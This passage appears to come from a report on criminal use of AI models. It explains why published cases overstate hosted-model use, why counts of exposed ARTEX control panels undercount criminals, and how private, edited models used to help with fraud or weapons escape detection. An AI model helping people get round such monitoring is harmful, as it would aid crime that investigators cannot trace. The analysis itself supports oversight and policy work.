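If criminals commit 1,000 offences with hosted models and 1,000 with private copies, and investigators trace 20% of the hosted-model offences and 1% of the private-copy offences, they document 200 cases with hosted models and 10 with private copies. Criminals would appear to use hosted models 20 times as often, although they use both equally. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the published cases cannot be used to estimate how common private use is.

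By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 copies of ARTEX's control panel that anyone could reach over the internet. The FBI says the true number is probably much higher, because the search misses copies behind firewalls or on private networks. Careful criminals are more likely to hide their copies, and some of the visible ones may belong to legitimate security testers. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many criminals use ARTEX, and it does not show whether any of them had edited a model.

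Private use of a model is even harder to detect when the crime does not involve computers. Breaking into a network leaves traces on it, even if they do not identify the model. Someone who asks a private copy for help with a fraud or a weapon leaves no trace outside their own computer until they act. If police later seize that computer, they might find an edited model and saved conversations, but only if the owner kept them.
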